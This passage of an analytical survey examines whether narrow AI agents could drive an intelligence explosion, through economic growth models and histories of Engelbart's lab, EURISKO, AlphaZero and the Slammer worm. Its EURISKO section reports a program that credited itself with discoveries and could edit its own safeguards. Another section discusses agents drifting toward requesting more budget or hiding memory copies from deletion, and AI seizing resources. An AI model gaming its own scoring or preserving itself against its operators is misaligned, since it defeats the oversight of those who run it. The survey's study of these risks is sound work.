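The assumption that σ equals 1 favours narrow agents, because it implies that one human researcher with enough coding agents could match any research team in the world. Models that treat research labour as a single quantity make an even stronger assumption. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* points out that these models imply some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

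### When one kind of work can't replace another

If σ is below 1, the threshold disappears. AI labour on the automated tasks grows until adding more hardly matters, and the pace then depends on the people doing the remaining tasks. Whatever share of the tasks AI has taken over, the exponent falls towards 1 − β, its value for research by a fixed number of people. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, connect this to Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of slowly improving sectors to take up a growing share of costs. In their account, essential tasks that are hard to improve hold growth back, however good machines become at everything else.

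That looks fatal for narrow agents, but it holds only while the share of automated tasks stays fixed. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* the share rises as AI improves. The part left to people is A^(−μ), which keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The efficiency of AI labour on automated tasks grows as A^η. (The derivation of r = 1 + λ − β treated A as efficiency itself, so η was 1.) With a fixed amount of computing power and a fixed number of people, growth runs away if, and only if, both of these hold:

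- λη > β, so that AI labour multiplies fast enough to outpace the rising difficulty of new ideas, and
- λμ > (1 − σ)β, so that the part left to people shrinks fast enough.

People become the bottleneck if only the efficiency condition holds. If only the condition on people's share holds, AI can attempt more and more tasks, but the same computers must cover all of them, so each task gets less computing power. An agent whose range never widens has μ = 0 and can't meet the condition on people's share. But AI doesn't have to be fully general at any date, as long as its range keeps widening quickly enough. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes another growth model with a similar result, in which a runaway can happen despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

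The paper also estimates whether the conditions hold. It bases its estimate of AI's range on "time horizons", which the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. For the leading models, this has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Given an assumption about how research hours divide between short and long tasks, each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that people still do. The results suggest that efficiency is a more likely obstacle than range. When total research effort doubles, both efficiency and the limit that people's tasks impose must at least double for the conditions to hold. The paper estimates that the limit rises about elevenfold, but efficiency only about 2.1-fold. Both conditions held in 49% of 200,000 simulations with varied inputs. Efficiency alone blocked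 the runaway in 37%, and range alone in 7%.

Those numbers are for the most advanced general models, which have become broader with each release, so they are weak evidence about an agent that can only file notes. They also measure a task's difficulty for AI only by its length. Persuading a hospital to share patient records may take an afternoon, but an AI that can do a week's worth of programming may not be able to do it. If research requires even a few such tasks, people's share of the work would not shrink smoothly.

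The computing power used for experiments could also be a bottleneck, but the model in the paper leaves it out. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tried to measure whether AI companies can replace computing power with more research labour, and two versions of the estimate gave opposite answers. The first put σ at 2.58, which means that labour easily replaces computing power. The second counted experiments at the scale of the largest models and found that labour and computing power are complements, each of little use without the other. If the second result is right, limited computing power would slow a fully general AI researcher just as much as a group of narrow ones.

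Bottlenecks can also arise inside the AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider a system whose total compute is the sum of two parts, only one of which AI can help improve. If the parts use equal compute at the start, cutting one to zero only doubles overall efficiency. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, as in making a trained model run faster, and less with new network designs. The likely outcome is a "growth spurt" that stalls until AI can also improve the other part.

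Forecasts differ on how quickly weak links will stop limiting growth. In *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), Jones and Tonetti fit a weak-link model to US data and find that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than workers at the same tasks. Automation raises growth mainly by moving work from people, who improve slowly, to machines, which improve quickly. In their fastest scenario, the economy grows by 13% a year in 2040. In a reply, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), the blogger Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner and so puts the figure at 30% or more. Both forecasts cover the whole economy, including building sites and hospitals. AI research takes place mostly on computers, so its weak links may well stop limiting progress earlier.

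### Many limited services instead of one general machine

Drexler (2019) argues in *Reframing Superintelligence* that an intelligence explosion doesn't need a machine that does all the research itself, like Good's ultraintelligent machine. AI research consists of loosely connected technical tasks, such as developing training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. Separate AI services could do these tasks, because none of them requires universal competence. As services take over more of the tasks, the feedback loop between better AI and better research gets faster, and Drexler sees no obvious limit to its speed. He calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, because the mechanisms are already at work and nobody has to invent a self-transforming agent first.

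In this picture, a developer builds a better version of a service from data on thousands of running copies, much as records of use train the next model. No system has to modify itself. Drexler stresses that learning and competence, which go together in people, can be separated in software. A released program can do its job for years without learning anything, and another program can acquire the same skill by downloading a file. The biologist's filing agent could improve every month through new versions from its developer, without editing its own scaffold.

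Drexler's argument counters the claim that a single system has to be general, but the collection of services still has to cover nearly every task in AI research. In his account, the explosion comes in the limit, when the services together perform all of these tasks, including developing new services. Amdahl's formula gives the same result whether one program does 95% of the work or a hundred programs do it together. Coordinating the services is also work, such as noticing that a benchmark no longer distinguishes good models from bad ones, or that a new training method calls for a different chip. Drexler expects ordinary software engineering methods to handle much of this by giving each service a clear boundary and a fixed interface, but people remain a bottleneck if they have to do the rest.

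*Book Review*, the essay on Drexler's report, predicted that human researchers would still apply the services' results, and that automating every part of AI research would be an odd project and nobody's first choice. That prediction looks much less plausible now that the leading AI companies publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research.

### Davidson's model of partial automation

Tom Davidson's takeoff model, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy published in 2023, shows how much difference incomplete automation could make. Davidson asked how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that organizations could profitably rearrange their work around the AI within a year. He admits the 20% is fairly arbitrary.

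He starts by estimating a distance. A developer would need more effective compute, meaning computing power multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, to train the 100% AI than the 20% AI. His best guess is 10,000 times as much, though he finds anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. He then works out how quickly developers would cover the distance:

| Version of the model | Years from 20% to 100% |
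|---|---|
| Simple calculation, people do all the research | 8 |
| More careful model of human investment, people do all the research | 12 |
| Same model, AI does the research tasks it can | 5 |
| Median after varying the uncertain inputs | about 3 |

AI that can't yet do everything accounts for the drop from 12 years to 5. Davidson's model already allows for bottlenecks, because σ is below 1. The results vary widely, with a tenth of the simulations taking less than 0.8 years and a tenth taking more than 12.5. In a footnote, Davidson says that the AI at the end could be one general system or many narrow ones working together, and that his model fits the second case better.

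So partial automation can speed up AI progress a lot before any system is general. It is less clear that narrow agents could widen the range of tasks they can do. In Davidson's model, that range widens because developers train larger and better systems, and he assumes that enough effective compute will eventually produce AI for every cognitive task. The model leaves out shortages of training data and delays between developing a system and using it. If automating a tenth of research tasks turned out to need something other than more compute, automation would stop at 90% of tasks, and the pace of research would again depend on how fast people did the rest.

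### General ability from a network of limited agents

General ability might also appear without anyone training a general system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do any task people routinely do. In the paper's example, four agents produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. One searches for market news and company filings, another extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a third writes and runs code to find trends. The fourth, an orchestrator, hands out the work and combines the results.

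Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect such networks mainly because of cost. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses buy cheaper ones that are good enough. Scaffolds also favor specialization, because a scaffold that encodes the working methods of one field often makes an agent worse in others. Common communication protocols then let agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents remains expensive, the network will stay sparse and general ability will come late, if at all. If it becomes nearly free, general ability could appear suddenly. The necessary skills might already be spread across thousands of agents when someone releases an orchestrator that is much better at matching tasks to them.

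People can also be part of the network. Tomašev and colleagues still count such a network as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hire people only for narrow or physical jobs. For example, the biologist's agents could choose the experiments while she does the pipetting.

A financial report is easy to divide up because people worked out how long ago, but there is no standard way to divide up an open research problem. Iterated amplification also assumes that there is a good way to split the problem. The orchestrator also has to choose the right agent for each task and judge its answer, and an agent that can do this for every subject is close to general itself. Tomašev and colleagues think a network might not need an orchestrator if agents could buy skills from one another in a market, but buyers would also have to recognize good work.

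Most agents run on the same few general models, so a network's broad abilities may come from the underlying model rather than from combining agents. Even if a network became general, its improvement would not be runaway unless it also produced better agents, or better ways of combining them, and did so faster each time.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a later Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) discuss what could happen after that point. They count large groups of agents and recursive improvement among four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence. They note that recursive improvement can be partial, as when AI selects or writes training data for the next model, which is a fairly narrow job. Like Ord, they expect such growth to level off eventually, though nobody knows when.

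### Would one agent outcompete the services?

Even if a collection of services could do AI research, a more unified and independent system might do it better. Many readers of *Book Review* who defended the older view against Drexler recommended Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern argues that a tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to act on it, so people who let their software act will get ahead of those who don't. Acting also makes a system better at learning, because it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to work on a hard problem. *Book Review* makes a similar point about people, who choose where to look, which books to read and whose advice to seek.

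The review also expresses doubt that services can handle problems with few past examples, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack. People rely on common sense for such problems, which comes from knowing a little about thousands of subjects. Drexler accepts that such reasoning may need new AI designs with broad knowledge of the world, but maintains that it would still be a service to a client and that the system providing it would not need to be an agent.

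Gwern's argument is mainly about agency, though, and an agent can be narrow. The biologist's filing agent already acts on its own and chooses what to read next, so within its small field it has the advantages Gwern describes. The argument counts against narrow agents only where dividing the work loses something. For example, an agent that follows a whole research project has the context to explain why an early experiment failed, which a specialist that joins later may lack. But specialists can cost less to run, which matters when a task comes up millions of times.

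### Is a narrow AI researcher narrow?

The program imagined earlier designs AI systems superbly and can't do anything else. It can't translate a menu, but it can build a translator if someone asks for one. Drexler gives little weight to the difference between having a capability and being able to build a system that has it. He defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and by that definition the program already has it. We can infer very little from the program's narrowness today about what it could bring about within a year.

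The program would still need data and computing power to train new systems. It can't build a translator without texts in the language, or a laboratory assistant without records of laboratory work. A program that was very good at designing algorithms but had no way to get data might keep improving algorithms and little else.

Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating "narrow" capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which produces economic value. Their condition for accelerating progress in algorithms depends only on narrow capability, so algorithms could improve faster and faster while AI's usefulness in the rest of the economy rose slowly, perhaps because the data for other skills was missing. They call this clean division a strong simplification. A real acceleration would probably also extend to other work that is easy to check, including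 much of mathematics and most programming.

Such a system would be narrow compared with a whole economy but far broader than a filing agent. So it is hard to find a program that is narrow enough to be reassuring and could also drive a runaway by itself. For a personal augmentation system, which skills it has matters more than how many. An agent that can only file notes doesn't help make the next model, but one that can only speed up training runs does, and a company can use it alongside other agents.

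### Benthall's argument from resistance

All these arguments assume that AI can keep improving if enough of the work is automated. Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, disputes this. He replies to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which describes the growth of a system's intelligence, I, as the effort that goes into improving it divided by its "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. If the effort rises in proportion to I and the resistance stays the same, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall lets the resistance rise with I as well. With simple numbers, the rate might be

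dI/dt = (2I + 1)/(I + 1).

The rate is 1.5 when I = 1, about 1.9 when I = 10, and never reaches 2, so intelligence grows in nearly a straight line and doesn't explode.

Benthall agrees with Drexler on one point that favours narrow agents. He observes that an intelligence explosion requires ability only in the domains that bear on increasing intelligence, whereas Bostrom defines superintelligence as outperforming people in virtually all domains. Benthall takes prediction as an example of such a domain and asks how a system that predicts by Bayes' rule, starting from prior beliefs and updating them on data, could improve by changing itself. It could calculate more accurately until its calculations were perfect, and faster up to the limit of its hardware. It has no intelligent way to improve its priors, since by definition they are whatever it believes before seeing data. That leaves better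 data, which it has to get from the outside world.

The limits are real, but Benthall doesn't show that today's systems are anywhere near them. Perfect Bayesian calculation is impossible in practice for almost any interesting problem, so current approximations may be much worse than the best ones a computer could run. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 in seven years. An AI that designs a successor can also use what it has learned to choose the successor's starting assumptions.

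His point about data is stronger. However good the biologist's agent becomes at reasoning, it can't work out from her notes whether an untested gene affects a disease, because someone has to grow the cells to find out. Data is less of a limit in programming and mathematics, where an agent can run code or check a proof and get new data in seconds, so a narrow runaway is more likely in those fields than in biology.

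### Control, resources and self-preservation

Gans (2018), an economist, suggests in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* that an AI might decline to build some of its own improvements. He uses Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which seizes the world's resources to do it. Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on specialist AIs with their own goals, and that any agent can take everything from a weaker one. If the paperclip AI switched on a specialist in accumulating power, the specialist would become stronger than it, take its resources and end paperclip production. A paperclip AI that foresaw this would leave the specialist switched off.

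The same AI would switch on research specialists, because they gather no power and it can withhold resources from them. The research specialists would avoid creating power specialists for the same reason. So Gans's argument gives little reason to doubt that narrow agents could take off. In his model, the chain of research improvements continues, and only the seizure of resources is prevented.

Even that protection depends on strong assumptions. Gans says that it fails for an integrated AI, which can improve itself directly and keep its original goal. The protection also requires an AI that understands the consequences of what it builds, and the biologist's agent doesn't consider them when it writes a script to extract gene names. A person could switch on the power specialist anyway. Research also isn't always separate from power, since an agent that studies software security will learn how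 to break into computers.

In takeoff stories, the AI usually has a reason to seek more resources. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, such as survival, greater intelligence and more resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. For the thesis to apply to a narrow agent, the agent would need to represent how its own survival or resources affect its task, and be able to act to secure them. A program that only translates French sentences into English can do neither, because it has no information about the electricity it runs on and can only produce text.

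Drexler argues that not every goal gives rise to these intermediate ones, and that systems with bounded goals could provide a complete range of services. An agent that has to sort today's mail by noon would gain nothing from buying a data centre. A bound on quantity may be less reliable than a bound on time. Gans repeats Bostrom's warning that an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips might never be certain of its count, and might use more and more resources to check it.

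Agents that are narrow only in their assigned tasks are different, because they run on a general model that already contains the information that computing costs money and that a deleted file can't be used. If the biologist's agent keeps whichever instructions lead to more completed jobs, it could end up with an instruction to request a larger budget, or to store a spare copy of its memory where she is unlikely to delete it. Selection for results is enough to produce such instructions, without any desire to survive. Drexler calls such tendencies "tropisms", the term for a plant's growth towards light. A whole market of AI services can have them, since the services that attract users also attract money and computing power.

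Benthall treats an AI's motivation to become more intelligent as necessary for an intelligence explosion, but a loop made of services doesn't require it, because people can supply the motivation. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which more capable AI earns a company more revenue, which the company spends on chips and data that make the next AI more capable. The software in that loop doesn't need any goals for its own future, as long as customers keep paying for it.

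## What past self-improving tools and programs did

People have been building loops of this kind since the 1960s. Engelbart's laboratory wrote software to help it write software. EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s, revised its own rules of thumb. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned board games by playing against themselves, and the computer worm Slammer copied itself across the internet. Each loop grew for a while and then stopped, for different reasons, some of which no longer apply.

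### Engelbart's laboratory

In 1963, Engelbart began receiving funding for his own laboratory at the Stanford Research Institute in California. He later named it the Augmentation Research Center and called its method bootstrapping. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes how the staff built a tool, used it in their own work while they were still inventing it, and refined it as they went. This was the plan from Engelbart's 1962 report, with the laboratory's own programmers as the first users. According to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he considered this strategy his most important achievement, well ahead of the mouse.

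The laboratory's main product was the On-Line System, or NLS. On 9 December 1968 Engelbart's group demonstrated it to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The audience watched people use it to write, edit, follow links between documents and hold a video conference. The user worked with a mouse in one hand and a five-key keyset in the other, pressing keys in combination. Charles Irby, who later joined the laboratory, said the demonstration "sent chills down your spine". By 1969 about 30 people worked at the laboratory, and the Computer History Museum puts the peak at 50.

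One pass through this loop could take years. One feature, the Journal, was a permanent, indexed record of the staff's messages and documents, whose entries could link to one another. The group conceived it in 1966, started to specify and program it only in 1969, and was using it regularly in 1970 and 1971. The staff liked it enough to file more than 30,000 entries in five years. But nothing in Bardini and Friedewald's history suggests that each new feature arrived sooner than the last.

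The next stage of Engelbart's plan was to extend the loop to users outside the laboratory. In 1967 he volunteered to run the information center for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, which the Pentagon's research agency ARPA was about to build. He hoped that people who came for information would stay and work in NLS, but most just wanted a library. Simpler mail programs were good enough for them, and the laboratory's own mail and Journal features never spread outside it. In January 1972 staff member Richard Watson reported in a memo that people at a network meeting regarded the laboratory as "somewhat of a joke".

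Watson explained the trouble in another memo the following year. The center had to build its services on NLS, so the staff tended to see the network's needs in terms of what NLS could do and missed some of its real needs. This is a weakness of bootstrapping itself, because when the builders are also the users, each round of improvement fits the tool more closely to people who already know it, and the builders learn little about what anyone else needs.

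The group also lost several of the engineers who had created NLS, who left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto. In 1972 Engelbart divided the staff into four discussion groups that had to meet for at least two hours a week, and they used the meetings to complain about unclear goals and about him. Some members tried a fashionable self-help seminar, and Engelbart offered to pay half the fee. ARPA ended its funding in 1974, and the institute sold the system to a company called Tymshare in 1977. Meanwhile the engineers at Xerox had adapted Engelbart's ideas to be easy for beginners, keeping the mouse but replacing the keyset with an ordinary keyboard.

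Engelbart's laboratory is not a clean test of bootstrapping, because losing its programmers and its sponsor would have stopped it whatever its feedback factor was. Still, the loop ran for about seven years before people started to leave, and Engelbart had skilled staff, steady funding and a better idea than almost anyone of where computing was going. If the tools had made their builders much faster at building tools, the laboratory's lead over the rest of the field should have been growing rapidly by 1970. Instead it was a few years ahead, and Xerox caught up by hiring its staff.

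### The UberTool exchange

In November 2008, during a debate with Yudkowsky about AI takeoff on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson imagined a company called UberTool. It would improve a set of tools, use the improved tools to improve them again, and continue in a rapid burst until it could take over the world. Hanson asked what would make such a business plan believable. The next day he named Engelbart as the person who had come closest to trying it, though Engelbart had never claimed that his team would take over the world.

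In *Friendly Teams*, Hanson said he didn't think Engelbart had missed a few key insights, and he doubted that traveling forward in time to see modern software would have made much difference. Good tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of people who build and use them. Hanson could think of small teams that had suddenly become powerful, but none that had done it with tools that rapidly improved one another. He asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to manage a takeoff if a tool takeoff is so implausible.

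Yudkowsky's reply focused on the work that tools don't speed up. Engelbart had correctly written that cutting and pasting on a screen would be much easier than retyping a page. But if he overestimated by a factor of ten how much of the labour of writing is typing and retyping, an expected gain of 20% becomes 2%. The rest of the labour is coming up with good sentences and arguments, which happens in the writer's brain, where a mouse doesn't help. Inventing better software also depends on good ideas, and the mouse hardly improved people's ability to come up with them, even though it helped people enter them faster. Very little of the gain therefore carried over into the next round of tools.

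Yudkowsky also argued that a small group produces too little of the progress it uses for a productivity gain to speed it up much. If a company creates 1% of the technical progress it uses and becomes 50% more productive, its progress speeds up by only 0.5%. The other 99% still arrives from outside at the old pace, and its competitors get it too. He also imagined a 50% boost that led to a further 10% and then a further 1%. These compound to about 67%, which is too little to compete with a world that has a thousand times as many brains. He thought the outcome would be different if UberTool were itself a mind that could take over more and more of the work the outside world was doing.

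One reader objected that the whole computing industry was an UberTool that had already succeeded, since nobody could arrange two billion transistors on a new chip without using the previous generation of chips. Yudkowsky agreed that the computer mouse had spread around the world, but described this as a broad, slow cascade that had merged into ordinary economic growth. The two positions are compatible. A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself in one laboratory may be close to self-sustaining across an industry, because the industry contains nearly all the people whose work feeds back into the loop.

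### What changes when agents write the tools

Coding agents now do much of the work that Engelbart's programmers did. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, describes 2026 as the year work with coding agents grew rapidly at OpenAI. The company's account of how its researchers use them refers to recursive self-improvement as "RSI" without defining the abbreviation.

Of Yudkowsky's arguments, the one about typing has held up least well. A text editor saves keystrokes, but an agent can write the whole program, find out why it fails and suggest a different approach, so agents now do some of the hidden labour. But his warning about overestimates still holds. When an agent finishes in ten minutes what used to take a programmer all day, she may forget that she spent half of that day deciding what to build and noticing that the first version was wrong. If she still has to do that half herself,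 she is at most twice as fast.

Agents weaken Hanson's point about small insights but don't refute it. An agent can work through hundreds of minor failures that would bore a person, and its model was trained on code and manuals from a very large community. A lone user therefore starts with much of what that community knew when the model was trained. But she doesn't get the experience of strangers who use her tools in ways she didn't foresee. Engelbart's staff couldn't discover what other people on the network wanted by using NLS themselves. Similarly, an agent that tests its tools only on one biologist's notes won't discover what a chemist would need.

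The argument about outside progress applies almost fully to a personal augmentation system. The biologist rents her model, so if most of this year's improvement in her system comes from the supplier's new release, her agent can speed up only the small part that it produces itself. An AI company that trains its own models is in a much better position because far more of the process happens inside it, although it still depends on other firms for its chips. So an AI takeoff is more plausible than a tool takeoff to the extent that AI replaces the people in the improvement process, and enough of them in one place, but a narrow agent replaces only some of them.

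### EURISKO

Engelbart's loop relied on people, but Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, tried to build one that ran mostly inside a program. His earlier program, AM, had explored elementary mathematics using heuristics, rules of thumb that suggest what to try next. AM rediscovered many familiar concepts before its progress stalled. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, Lenat and Brown attribute this to its inability to find new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. Making heuristics another subject for the program to explore seemed a simple step, and Lenat built EURISKO to do this.

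Lenat's 1983 paper *EURISKO* describes one round of the self-improvement loop. One of EURISKO's heuristics was to try generalizing any operator that had often succeeded. Heuristics counted as operators, so EURISKO applied this one to a heuristic called H12 and changed an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The new conditions marked the heuristic as relevant much more often, but it was never actually relevant more often than before. EURISKO deleted the new version and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, which forbade replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

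EURISKO became famous for playing the Trillion Credit Squadron version of *Traveller*, a war game in which players spend a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts by hand describing the game. EURISKO then designed fleets, simulated battles lasting 2 to 30 minutes each, and turned the differences between winners and losers into rules for designing the next fleet. The gains did feed back into later designs, because EURISKO started with random mutations and then used what it had learned to guide them.

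EURISKO began with about twenty large, fairly fast ships, the kind of fleet most human players would bring. It ended with 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the enemy sank about 15 of them in the first exchange of fire and lost 5 of its own. After four exchanges, EURISKO had 46 ships left and the enemy had one. The fleet won the US national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organizers changed the rules, and EURISKO won again in 1982 with fast, unarmoured ships. Some of its general heuristics had carried over, such as a preference for designs that were nearly as extreme as the game's rules allowed.

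Lenat had a large part in EURISKO's wins. The program ran overnight, for a total of 1,300 hours, and each morning he removed heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. One full cycle, including his review, therefore took about half a day. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit and EURISKO 40%, but insisted that neither could have won alone. The journalist George Johnson, writing in 1984, also mentions "some help from its inventor".

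EURISKO's discoveries were also very specific to the game. Under the game's rules, the first hit on a ship's crew reduced their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, which made the first hit harmless. Lenat acknowledges that most of its findings were loopholes like this, with little application to real ships.

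EURISKO was less successful at improving itself in other areas. In about 500 hours of work on mathematics, it evaluated a thousand new concepts and rated 200 of them as interesting. Eleven of these were valuable new heuristics, but none was both powerful and specific to the mathematics it was working on. It sometimes sped up its own code by replacing a function with a faster one, but most such replacements introduced errors. Every time it rewrote the code that controlled its own operation, it introduced a bug.

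One new heuristic rose almost to the maximum score, and Lenat's team at first couldn't see why. Whenever any rule produced a promising conjecture, this heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. The team found such tricks hard to prevent because EURISKO could edit any safeguard they wrote. They eventually made a small part of the program impossible for EURISKO to edit, for the same reason that the agent in *Self-Harness* cannot change its own evaluation. Another heuristic called for deleting all machine-made heuristics because they were terrible, and it happened to be among the first that EURISKO deleted.

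Lenat's explanation of the program's limits changed over time. In 1983 he stressed the language in which it stored its ideas. AM had worked because small changes to short mathematical definitions often give other sensible definitions. EURISKO's heuristics were at first long blocks of code, and a blind change to a long block almost always breaks it. Lenat's team divided the blocks into labelled parts until the average piece shrank from 60 lines to 3, and useful changes became common again. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) also identifies the close fit between a representation's form and its meaning as a lesson of the project. But when a program builds new ideas out of old ones, the ideas become longer and more complicated, so somebody has to keep improving the language. EURISKO could define new labels itself, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but people had done much of the work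 of improving the language.

A few years later, Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987), in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge*, attributed the failure of AM and EURISKO to keep improving to how little the programs knew. They compared them to a campfire that goes out because it is too small, and too far from the trees, to start a bigger fire. They argued that learning happens at the edge of what one already knows, so a program that knows little learns slowly. On this view, the loop would have had a higher feedback factor, k, if it had started with more knowledge. Lenat's remedy was Cyc, a project in which people typed in the common knowledge that newspapers assume their readers have. Lenat (1989), in *When Will Machines Learn?*, reported about half a million entries and expected that around 1994 it would become cheaper to let Cyc learn mostly by itself, but that date passed without a takeoff.

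*Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques*, a LessWrong post, notes that Lenat's later work based on EURISKO doesn't seem to have produced anything else of practical use. Lenat's own account is more favorable and includes a compact new component for three-dimensional computer chips. The post also says that he never released the source code, so outsiders couldn't tell how much of the fleet design was the program's. Enthusiasts have since obtained a copy and run it on a simulation of the old hardware.

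If lack of knowledge was the main obstacle, today's agents should get further than EURISKO before they stall. A language model contains most of the knowledge Lenat wanted to type into Cyc, and it can usually write code that runs when it revises a tool, so it doesn't have to rely on blind changes. The heuristic that was credited with discoveries it hadn't made shows a more lasting problem, which is that a program that keeps its own score can raise the score without getting better. More knowledge doesn't prevent this, and may give the program more ways to do it.

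### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

A program can't easily fake a win at Go, because the rules determine who won. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero in October 2017. It started with the rules of Go and random moves, and learned only from games against itself. During those games, its search and its move predictor improved each other.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. After three days it had played 4.9 million games against itself, or about 19 every second, and it beat that older version by 100 games to 0. A larger version, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, the strongest earlier program, by 89 games to 11. AlphaZero followed in December 2017 and applied nearly the same method to chess and shogi (Japanese chess) as well. It overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after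 four hours, and the shogi program Elmo after two. This training took a great deal of computing, with about 5,000 specialized chips generating the games.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had already returned to their old argument in October 2017, when AlphaGo Zero came out. Yudkowsky saw it as evidence for sudden, local gains. One company had taken a fairly simple design, discarded centuries of human knowledge about Go, and produced a stronger player. It hadn't needed a large community to supply small insights, or even a program that redesigned itself. Hanson answered that Go is a single, well-defined task. He expects a mind that can do most human jobs to need many different tools, so a big jump in one task is weak evidence about how quickly anyone could assemble them all.

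Both had a point. AlphaGo Zero is a clear counterexample to the idea that every skill needs thousands of insights from outside, but it improved only at Go. Its rating rose steeply at first and then more slowly, and the training loop changed only how the network judged positions and chose moves. Getting better at Go didn't help it design a better network, a better training method or a faster chip. DeepMind's engineers did all of that work between versions, so the loop had none of the feedback that could have led to a wider takeoff.

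Self-play also depends on conditions that most work doesn't meet. A computer can simulate a game of Go exactly, in seconds and for almost nothing, and the rules determine who won. A player that trains against itself always has an opponent of the right strength, because the opponent improves as it does. The biologist's agent has to wait for laboratory results, and no rule determines which of two summaries of the same paper is better.

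AlphaZero's skill did not transfer even between games. It trained a separate network for each one, starting from random play. The method did transfer, but people had to apply it to each new problem. In 2022 DeepMind did this with AlphaTensor, which treats the search for faster ways to multiply matrices as a single-player game. It found several that improved on the best known methods. Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, so a descendant of a Go program did contribute to AI itself. The gain was small, and it depended on someone noticing that the problem could be turned into a game with an exact score.

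### The Slammer worm

A program can also spread explosively without learning anything. Slammer, also called Sapphire, was a computer worm that appeared on 25 January 2003 and spread by copying itself from one machine to another. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) found that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, and that within ten minutes the worm had reached more than 90% of the machines it could infect.

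A fuller paper by the same team, *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003), puts the total at 75,000 machines or more. Getting there from a single copy takes just over 16 doublings, which at 8.5 seconds each is about two minutes and twenty seconds. The real worm couldn't keep up that pace for long. After about three minutes its growth slowed, because the copies were competing for the capacity of the network. It would have slowed soon anyway, since it was running out of machines. A worm that looks for its targets at random tends to follow the logistic equation,

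dN/dt = gN(1 − N/K),

where N is the number of infected machines, K is the number that it can infect, and g is the initial growth rate. While N is small, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is exponential. When half of the machines are infected, each copy finds new ones at half the original rate, and when N reaches K growth stops. Had Slammer kept doubling every 8.5 seconds for the full ten minutes, there would have been about 10^21 copies.

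Each copy of Slammer at first led to more than one further copy, so in chain-reaction terms k was above 1. But this k counts copies, not improvements. Every copy was the same program, including its author's programming mistakes, and the worm never got better at spreading. Speed didn't determine how far a worm spread, either. Code Red, a 2001 worm, took 37 minutes to double the number of machines it had infected, about 260 times as long as Slammer, but it infected more than 359,000 machines.

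Slammer did harm although it never became more capable and contained no code intended to do damage. Its traffic overloaded networks, which caused airlines to cancel flights and cash machines to stop working. Administrators reacted quickly by human standards, and many sites were blocking the traffic within an hour, but the worm had infected almost every machine it could well before then. Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such programs would have to be automatic.

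Extra copies of a competent coding agent add labour, whereas extra copies of the Slammer worm added only traffic. This matters for takeoff because, if that labour goes into AI research, it can make the next generation of AI more capable. The agents also need far more computing power than a worm does. Someone has to pay for the chips that run them, unless they take over other people's machines as Slammer did.

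## Experiments on agents that rewrite their own software

EURISKO depended on Lenat, who reviewed its work every morning and threw out its bad rules. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, point out that today's agents still need something to do this judging. Most recent experiments use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that software can score automatically. The loop can then run for days without a person, and the scores measure its progress.

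### One cycle, step by step

Take a coding agent whose only editing tool replaces a whole file at a time. One cycle of self-improvement might go like this:

1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, such as repairing faults in open-source programs, while software records every step.
2. A model reads the records of the failed attempts and finds that the agent often damages working code when it retypes a long file.
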